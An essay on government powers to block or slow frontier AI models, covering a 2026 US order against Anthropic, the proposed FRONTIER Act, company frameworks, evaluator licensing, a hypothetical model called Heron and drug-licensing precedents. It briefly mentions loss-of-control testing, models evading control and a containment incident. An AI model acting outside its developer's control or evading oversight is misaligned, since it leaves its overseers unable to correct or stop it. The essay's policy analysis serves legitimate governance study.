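# Government power to block AI models from a market or slow their development

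## What it means to block a model or slow its development

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

A government blocks an AI model when it stops the developer from releasing the model in a market or continuing to offer it there. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, and a pause or moratorium is a slowdown that stops some activity entirely for a period. Both ideas predate AI. Regulators ground aircraft and refuse to approve medicines, and scientists have suspended whole lines of research. But developers make and deliver AI models in unusual ways, which causes much of the legal difficulty.

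To make an AI model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Many commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an API, an interface that connects the customer's software to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and few companies can afford to build them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), roughly 10,000 times as many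 as GPT-2. Based on that trend, Belfield expected that regulators would have to watch only five to ten companies.

### Where a state can act

The earliest place to intervene is the supply of chips. Belfield compared the AI supply chain with the trade in nuclear goods. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. A state with authority over one of those companies can refuse it permission to export, as the United States has done with advanced chips bound for China. Belfield also suggested a domestic version, in which a company could accumulate large numbers of chips only if it submitted to safety oversight. The power to withhold chips belongs to the exporting state and a few suppliers. Withholding them restricts the buyer's harmless uses as well as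 harmful ones, and has no effect on chips already installed or models already trained.

A state can also intervene at the training stage. It can require notice of a large run, demand a risk assessment, or withhold permission until the assessment satisfies it, much as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The developer can stop a run, and so can the data centre's operator if that is a different company. Nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, so legislators use the amount of computation as a proxy and apply extra scrutiny above a threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

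Any such rule depends on detecting undeclared runs. Belfield described a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Once training ends, the developer's own staff can start using the model. Product rules tend not to cover this internal deployment, since the company has not yet sold the model. Internal deployment matters because staff can use the model to help build its successor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named automated research that speeds up other dangers as one of four risks for which developers should face mandatory testing. At this stage, only the developer controls whether the model runs, and an authority would first have to learn that the model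 exists. Some legal tools do apply inside the company. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

A model is easiest to stop when it is released through the company's servers. Customers receive the model's answers but never its weights, so the developer can cut off all of them within hours and restore access the same way. It can also cut off only some customers, or add a filter that blocks certain requests. Cloud companies that resell access can also cut off their own customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as places where access had to be restored after the June shutdown.

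Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can withhold them, and a government can forbid their release. Once they are published, the developer has lost control of the model, as Khawam noted in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), and cannot get it back. A state can still pressure the sites and cloud companies that host copies within its reach, but a copy on a private machine abroad will keep running.

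The last point is continued sale. The law on ordinary products distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which also takes the product back from people who have it. For a model on the developer's servers, the two are nearly the same, because customers have nothing to hand back and ending supply ends use. Anthropic could therefore object to "recalling a commercial model" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), even though it only had to switch off access. For an open-weight model, the two are very different, because a government can order a withdrawal but a full recall is close to impossible.

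### Four kinds of intervention

Suppose a company called Tarn finishes training a model, Heron, in March and plans to sell access from May. Heron turns out to be so good at finding flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants that a person with little skill could use it to shut down a plant.

Under approval regulation, also called licensing, Tarn may not sell Heron until an authority has agreed. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) describes a scheme in which companies must demonstrate safety through testing, threat modelling and analysis before they may market a product. It considers separate approval requirements for training, the release of weights and API access. If the authority refuses in April, or has not yet decided, Heron stays off the market in May. No customer loses a service, because Heron was not yet on sale. Tarn may still use Heron in its own offices unless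 the rule also covers internal deployment.

Under withdrawal, Heron goes on sale in May and the authority orders it off the market in August. By then hospitals and banks may have built it into their systems, so the order would interrupt their work. Unlike under licensing, Heron stays on sale if the authority does nothing, and the government has to gather its evidence and probably defend it in court while people continue to use the model. If Tarn published the weights in May, the August order would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

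Conditions on access allow Heron to be released only to some people or only in a certain form. Tarn might give it to forty water utilities and a list of vetted security firms in May, so that they can find and repair the flaws, and release it to everyone in September. Sexton, in *Check Before Launch* (2026), recommended this sort of tiered release, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. At least one limited release has happened at a government's request. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026 as a preview for a small group of partners whose names the government had seen, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conditions can also apply to the product, such as a filter that refuses questions about industrial control systems. The advantage of conditions is that they can be proportionate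 to the problem. Rasser, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), complained that the United States had no trusted process for choosing a proportionate remedy and fell back on blunt ones. The drawback is that somebody has to decide who gets access.

A slowdown applies to the model after Heron and does not restrict Heron itself. If Tarn planned to start training a successor in June with ten times the computation, a cap on the size of training runs or a six-month moratorium on large ones would delay that successor, however well Heron sold. Blocking Heron, by contrast, might not slow Tarn's research at all, at least until the lost revenue started to affect the company. If Tarn slows down alone, its rivals overtake it, so proposals for a slowdown usually try to bind several developers at once. That raises problems in domestic competition law and in agreements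 between countries.

A government can combine these measures. It could license Heron's release, attach conditions to the licence and withdraw the model if Tarn broke them, all without restricting the successor.

### Findings and powers

Each of these measures needs someone to establish the facts, such as whether a training run was above the threshold, whether Heron can help a novice shut down a water plant, or whether Tarn's filter holds when a determined person tries to get round it. A verification regime is the set of bodies, tests and inspections used to establish them. Its methods include trying to extract dangerous help from a model, reading a developer's records and auditing data centres. Martin and Kelly, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argued that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

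Some of the testing requires government involvement. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explains that evaluations bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments can access.

Suppose a government laboratory tests Heron in April and reports that it is dangerous. Tarn can read the report and still release Heron the next morning, because a finding about what a model can do binds nobody until a law attaches a consequence to it. That law would have to settle what counts as dangerous, who decides, and whether a ban follows automatically or at an official's discretion. It would also need a penalty for a company that ignored the ban.

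Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, private auditors would report dangerous models, but only an order from the Secretary of Commerce would bind the company. Sexton explained that auditors who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton also noted that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

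The existing institutions divide the work of finding and the power to act in different ways:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for risks to national security under voluntary agreements with developers.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the same department, runs US export controls and can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public rulemaking.
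- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and the Commission, the sole enforcer of those rules according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, can restrict a model or have it withdrawn.
- The UK AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the British government with the cooperation of the companies that make them.

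In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", TechSpot reported in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). CAISI's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The duties listed there include evaluations, guidelines and voluntary agreements, but no authority to forbid a release. Sexton put CAISI's budget at $15 million and noted that a developer can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time.

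Britain's AI Security Institute is in a similar position. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised a report in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, credited the AI Security Institute with world-class technical capacity but found it cut off from regulatory action. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. In August 2026 the AI minister defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

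Company promises have the same weakness as findings. Six US companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). TechSpot found nothing in the accord about what would happen to a company that broke its promises.

A government can also block or slow a model with little formal assessment of its risks. Sexton complained that the June order was not based on a systematic evaluation and that nobody had determined Fable 5 to be riskier than other models. An official request can work as a block even where no statute authorises one, if the company believes that refusing would harm it more than delay. The Center for American Progress interpreted OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 as an example of this, since it came two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

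### Why governments might want such powers, and why others object

Supporters worry most about harm that is severe and hard to undo. Governments have often built safety regimes after a disaster. Mark and Scher gave the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was created after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argued that with a sufficiently capable AI system, responding after a disaster may be too late. Amodei wanted a government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards. Competition also discourages developers from delaying a release. A developer that holds a model back for another two months of testing loses customers to its rivals, but a rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage.

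Objectors argue first that blocking a model prevents harm but also deprives the public of its benefits, such as help with software and research. Amodei conceded that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Rasser warned in War on the Rocks that each unpredictable interruption of American models could push users towards Chinese ones.

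Another concern is political abuse. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), Londono argued that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. The Center for American Progress described a hypothetical administration that secretly gave the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denied it to the Democratic National Committee.

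The remaining objection is that licensing may protect the firms already at the top, because a large company can afford testing and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can. When Amodei called for government power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

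## How a testing body could gain the power to refuse a release

Neither CAISI nor the UK AI Security Institute can keep a model off the market. A law that gave a testing body that power would have to define a dangerous result and name someone to act on it. It would also have to specify which developers it covered, who tested their models, and what happened if tests were still running when a developer wanted to release a model.

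Several detailed proposals appeared in the United States within eight weeks in the summer of 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Anthropic followed on 10 June with its *Advanced AI Framework* and Amodei's essay. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of their draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

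Anthropic had not asked for a blocking power earlier because, according to Amodei's essay, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Amodei feared that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices. The company changed its position because of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now compares frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground, and expects to want even stricter rules if models come to resemble nuclear materials.

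### Which developers the rules would cover

All the proposals are aimed at a handful of companies, but they use different criteria. OpenAI's blueprint covers "the most capable" models and gives no figure. Anthropic (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combine a threshold for training computation with a measure of the company's size.

| Proposal | Training computation | Size of company | Main duties |
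|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | above 10^25 FLOP | over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | testing, outside review, risk reports every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | above 10^26 FLOP | any | a public report on each new model, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | above 10^26 FLOP | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
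| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | above 10^26 FLOP | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

Because of the tenfold gap in computation between the two thresholds, GPT-4 would, on Belfield's estimate, fall above Anthropic's and well below the bill's. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that officials may raise the bill's thresholds but never lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, some of those models will fall entirely outside the bill. Anthropic expects this problem and suggests that a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually have to replace the one based on FLOP.

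The thresholds also bear on the charge that large developers want rules that protect them. A start-up with $20 million to spend has no obligations under Anthropic's framework and would probably have none under the bill. The burden falls on a company about to join the leaders. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) compared the audit and evaluation requirements to a tollbooth at that point. The fee is probably a weak barrier, since a company that has already spent a billion dollars on AI can afford an evaluator. Delay could hurt it more, because a newcomer has little to sell until its first large model clears testing, while an established rival can keep selling last year's model.

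There is a subtler version of the charge, which I find harder to answer.

OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the developers it will measure. Khan warned that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI systems also defines what counts as dangerous. Khan asked for published methods, independent validation, and a public body with the final say over the text, but did not propose excluding the companies, because they have much of the expertise.

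### Who tests, and who chooses the tester

OpenAI would have the government run the main test. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation of their capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk before public release.

Anthropic proposes starting with private evaluators. Developers would test their own models in four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control (a model acting outside its developer's control), and automated research that could speed up the other three. At least one outside evaluator would then see the unredacted results, work with the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating where it disagreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would accept either a government agency in this role or a "regulatory market" of private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

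The FRONTIER Act adopts a version of that second arrangement. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license private "independent verification organizations". Every very large developer would have to hire one, which would report at least every six months on the company's safety practices as a whole, including its internal use of models. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a level of risk that would make a less useful one fail.

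Private testing encourages what Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose and relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep evaluators strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A lenient evaluator would therefore risk its licence only after a failure came to light. The bill also protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason to be strict.

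Khan questioned whether private evaluators were needed. The US government uses accredited private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many for its own staff to check. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

That would leave all the work to an agency that may not be able to do it. The Great American AI Act draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. Khan expected specialists' salaries and classified computing facilities to strain even that budget. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. As the LessWrong post observed, it creates the Under Secretary in a single line of definitions, with no budget or special hiring powers, and gives the new office 180 days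 to write its main regulations. Congress could amend the bill to add the missing budget and hiring powers. In June, the House science committee approved a separate bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### What happens after a bad result

Under OpenAI's blueprint, if a model tested badly, CAISI would recommend changes and the developer would have to disclose the findings and its response, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Khan described the arrangement as closer to a well-funded government "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, than to a gate. Khan thought disclosure and later liability would be workable for most risks and weakest for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit does not undo a disaster.

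Anthropic's framework offers legislators a set of options for going further. A government agency would look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published a required system card (the public report on a model's abilities and risks), risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
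4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. The ban could apply to procedural failures as well as dangerous models, so a developer that hired an unqualified evaluator could lose permission to release its next model even if nobody had shown the current one to be unsafe.

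Anthropic pairs these remedies with safeguards against abuse. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary measures available if a catastrophe were imminent. It would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standards, and a developer could seek fast judicial review. The agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

This last limit protects developers from an official with a grudge, but it can also keep the agency from acting on a real danger. If a government laboratory found a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the agency could not act on that finding. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or short of time, which may be untrue. Stricter limits on official discretion therefore make it more important who picks the evaluator.

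The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether or not an evaluator had referred the case. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An order could cover development and internal use as well as sale. It could also apply only to certain customers, or only until the developer adds a particular safeguard.

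The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days and need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could also demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court ruled otherwise. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

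The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but decides alone, which could raise concerns about favouritism. The bill has no equal-treatment rule like Anthropic's, but it offers a different protection by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official acted on that ground without using the procedure. The clause seems relevant to episodes like the June order against Anthropic, although a government that gave a different reason for its order could argue that the clause did not apply.

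The bill's test for emergency orders is much stricter than its test for evaluators, who may find a company's safeguards inadequate without concluding that a catastrophe is imminent. The developer must then explain within 14 days what it will do about the evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator must give an opinion on that response. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to respond, but it does not clearly require the developer to accept the recommendations.

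Developers' own promises may close part of that gap. Large developers would have to publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they decide whether to release a model. If a company promised to hold back any model that failed a certain test and then released one anyway, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the promise. The registration rule falls short of a licence. A large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day.

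### The other bills and the state laws

The Great American AI Act draft ran to 269 pages, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another online commentary, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of its provisions on frontier oversight. The draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute, assigned its director most of the duties that the later bill gives the Under Secretary, and overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Six days after the draft came out, Anthropic called for a blocking power beyond anything in current law or existing congressional proposals, which suggests that the company did not think the draft contained an equivalent.

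In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part in the programme and providing the information it required, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a pass mark that a model must reach before release, but it would require the department to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

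None of these proposals had become law by the autumn of 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for the committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

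The states have moved faster, but their laws focus on disclosure. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. SB 53, which is already in force, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but no California official approves models before release. New York came closest to a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the prohibition.

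The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would override state rules on the subjects the Act covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three state laws as targets. The clause would also bar states from requiring certification or other approval of a model, on grounds of catastrophic risk, as a condition of release. Obernolte and Trahan want one national standard instead of differing state rules. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

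Khan warned that OpenAI's plan could override state laws before the federal tests existed. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness because it sets no delay for preemption. Large developers would get a year to publish their frameworks, and their duty to hire an evaluator would start at least a year after the first suitable evaluator gets a licence. The Secretary could use the emergency power in the meantime, but would have little of the information that the bill expects evaluators to supply.

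### One model at the deadline

Tarn, the imaginary company from the previous section, plans to release Heron on 1 May. Tarn is large enough for every proposal to cover it. Heron passes its biology tests but fails a cyber test, because a novice can still bypass its filter and get working instructions for shutting down a water plant. The test for loss of control will take another four weeks.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, Tarn may release Heron on 1 May. Tarn must publish the cyber result and explain its response, which might be a better filter or only an argument that CAISI is wrong. The unfinished test does not prevent the release either, because a developer may release without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline for lack of staff, equipment or time.

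The outcome is less certain under Anthropic's framework, which requires regular independent evaluation but does not spell out a government decision before every release. If Tarn goes ahead, the cyber result could count as the fourth violation if the evaluator judges the risk significant with Heron's filter in place. The unfinished test could count as the third if the evaluator did not get enough time. The agency could then ask for fines and a ban on Tarn's next model. The framework provides for restrictions on Heron itself only in extreme cases. Amodei's essay, with its comparison to aircraft, suggests a firmer barrier before release than these remedies.

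Under the FRONTIER Act, Tarn can publish its report on Heron and start selling on 1 May, because nothing blocks the release automatically. If the evaluator decides that the cyber failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary then serves a provisional order on 10 May limiting Heron to water utilities and security firms, Tarn has until 20 May to request a hearing. If it makes the request that day, a decision is due by 19 June. The Secretary must issue a final order by about 24 June or the restriction lapses. The Secretary could have started the same process in April, before any customer had access, but the bill does not require anyone to examine Heron by then. The missing loss-of-control test would have no effect by itself, although the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment.

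The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let Heron go on sale if Tarn had cooperated fully with the testing programme. Under California law, whether Heron could go on sale would depend on what Tarn had promised in its own framework.

Khan's sharpest criticism of OpenAI was about what happens when the agency misses its deadline, because automatic permission to release a model constrains developers least when the agency is most overloaded. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead. That would help with Heron, whose test needs only four weeks, but if a test keeps overrunning, the law must eventually either allow or forbid the release. If it forbids release, an underfunded or hostile agency can block a model by doing nothing. A workable rule might require the agency to give reasons for each extension and let the developer challenge them in court.

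It is hard even to say when a test for loss of control has finished. Khan noted that there are no accepted measures of loss of control or of a system's ability to improve itself. Critics can fairly ask how a government could refuse a release based on a test with no agreed pass mark. Anthropic's first three violations partly answer this, because an agency can establish whether a qualified evaluator had proper access and enough time even when experts disagree about the score. But this can only show that somebody tested the model carefully. The case for refusing a model because of its test results is much stronger for cyber abilities, where evaluators can watch a model find a working attack.

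### How voluntary testing becomes a condition of sale

A test can become hard to avoid even without a law that forbids the sale of untested models. Government purchasing is the most direct way. Khan counted a "procurement gate" among the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint. If federal departments agreed to buy only models that had completed a CAISI evaluation, Tarn could still decline the test, but it would lose those departments as customers. Contractors that wanted to build Heron into products for the government would drop it too. A developer with few government customers could still refuse the test. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to set rules for their own purchases, so a state that could no longer license models could still refuse to buy untested ones.

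Licensing the evaluators can have a similar effect. To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator must submit a plan that includes its methods and benchmarks, and the Under Secretary must find every part of it adequate. The Under Secretary could therefore insist on a demanding cyber test without ruling on Heron. Very large developers must hire a licensed evaluator or face penalties of up to $1 million a day, so the test would apply to them through their contracts with evaluators. If only two or three organisations held licences, and each feared losing its licence over a risky client, Tarn might struggle to find one willing to take it on.

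Liability puts further pressure on developers after the test. Suppose Tarn publishes Heron's failed cyber result, releases the model anyway, and somebody uses it to shut down a plant. The people harmed could cite the published result to show that Tarn knew of the danger. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability, but Khan found that it left out who could sue, what standard of care would apply, and whether following the rules would count as a defence. Those details matter because developers would seek a clean evaluation without being told to if it helped them in court. Anthropic says that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself create immunity or a presumption against liability under state law.

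Insurers could turn that legal risk into a commercial requirement for evaluation. None of these proposals requires developers to buy insurance, but a hospital might refuse to use Heron unless Tarn had cover, and an insurer might refuse cover without a completed evaluation. Tarn would then face a refusal with no hearing or published reasons. Insurance is also a poor guide to the largest risks, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit and a company's loss stops at bankruptcy, so neither has to account for the full cost of a catastrophe in its prices.

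## Licensing precedents: medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Amodei's comparison of frontier models to aircraft is one of several that people in AI policy have drawn with older industries. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a possible order under which new models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. Each can keep a product off the market by withholding approval.

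### Medicines and the two defaults

In 1937 American law did not forbid the sale of a poisonous drug. That summer the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, a treatment for streptococcal infections, in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

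The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could seize the drug only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, so the FDA could charge the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it. In the June 2026 order against Anthropic, officials worried about a product's safety also used a law written for another purpose.

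Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company did not need the FDA's approval and could start selling if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. The FDA could extend that period to 180 days, and it could refuse to accept an incomplete application. Such refusals led to disputes, including one in which the promoters of Krebiozen, a supposed cancer remedy, argued in court that their 1954 application had taken effect automatically even though the government had told them it was incomplete.

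The most famous test of the 1938 rule began in September 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in some two dozen countries already prescribed for morning sickness. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* describes the review team as a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer, Frances Kelsey, who had been at the agency for a month. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and kept refusing the application as the company sent more. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually numbered more than 10,000 worldwide.

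Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide off the American market, but companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors to try on their patients. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI models, counts 17 babies born in the United States with defects from the drug. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap for internal deployment and for previews given to selected customers.

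Since the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), nobody has been allowed to sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The agency has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but if it misses the deadline, the drug still cannot be sold. The company must also prove that the drug works, with "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The government may refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous if there is too little information to tell whether it is safe.

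The difference matters in practice when a regulator is overworked or unsure. A drug that nobody has had time to examine goes on sale under the 1938 rule but waits under the 1962 rule. The 1938 rule therefore exposes patients to bad drugs, while the 1962 rule deprives them of good ones. These errors have different political consequences, because the victims of a poisonous drug can be identified, while a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never have heard of it. A regulator that must approve drugs before they are sold therefore has a reason to be too cautious.

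OpenAI's proposal would follow the 1938 default by letting a developer release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline. The FRONTIER Act is more permissive because it would not require a developer to apply at all. Under the 1962 rule, Tarn could not start selling Heron on 1 May with its loss-of-control test unfinished, even if every completed test had gone well.

The 1962 law also lets the government withdraw approval from a drug already on sale, after a hearing, if new evidence undermines the case for it. If there is an "imminent hazard to the public health", the head of the department can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards, but may not delegate that decision. A company that loses can go to a federal appeals court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders resemble these powers, but without the requirement for approval before sale.

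Salvador argues that a regulator with the power to force recalls also controls release, which effectively makes it an approval regulator. The history of medicines suggests that this goes too far. With a recall power in 1937, the FDA would not have needed its argument about the word "elixir", but the first patients would still have died before the agency used that power.

The 1962 law also required the FDA to withdraw earlier approvals of drugs that lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, with transitional protection for drugs already on the market (U.S. Supreme Court, 1973). An AI licensing law would need a similar rule for models that businesses already depend on.

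Today a drug company starts with laboratory and animal studies, then runs trials in several phases, which can involve thousands of patients. It submits all the results, and a team of FDA experts takes six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. The trials can take a decade, so most of the delay comes from gathering evidence rather than from FDA review.

This works because researchers can count a drug's failures, for example by comparing deaths or heart attacks in patients who took it with those in patients who did not. Every pill of an approved drug also contains the same molecule. The FDA has decades of data on earlier drugs and an office of statisticians to check companies' calculations. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), a paper by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell that Salvador quotes, describes approval regulation as suited to a world of "large samples and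 well-defined risks", which AI does not yet offer. Testers can run a model on the same problem ten thousand times, far more cheaply than any clinical trial, but they don't know how often the results will lead to serious harm once millions of people have the model.

### What drug approval costs and saves

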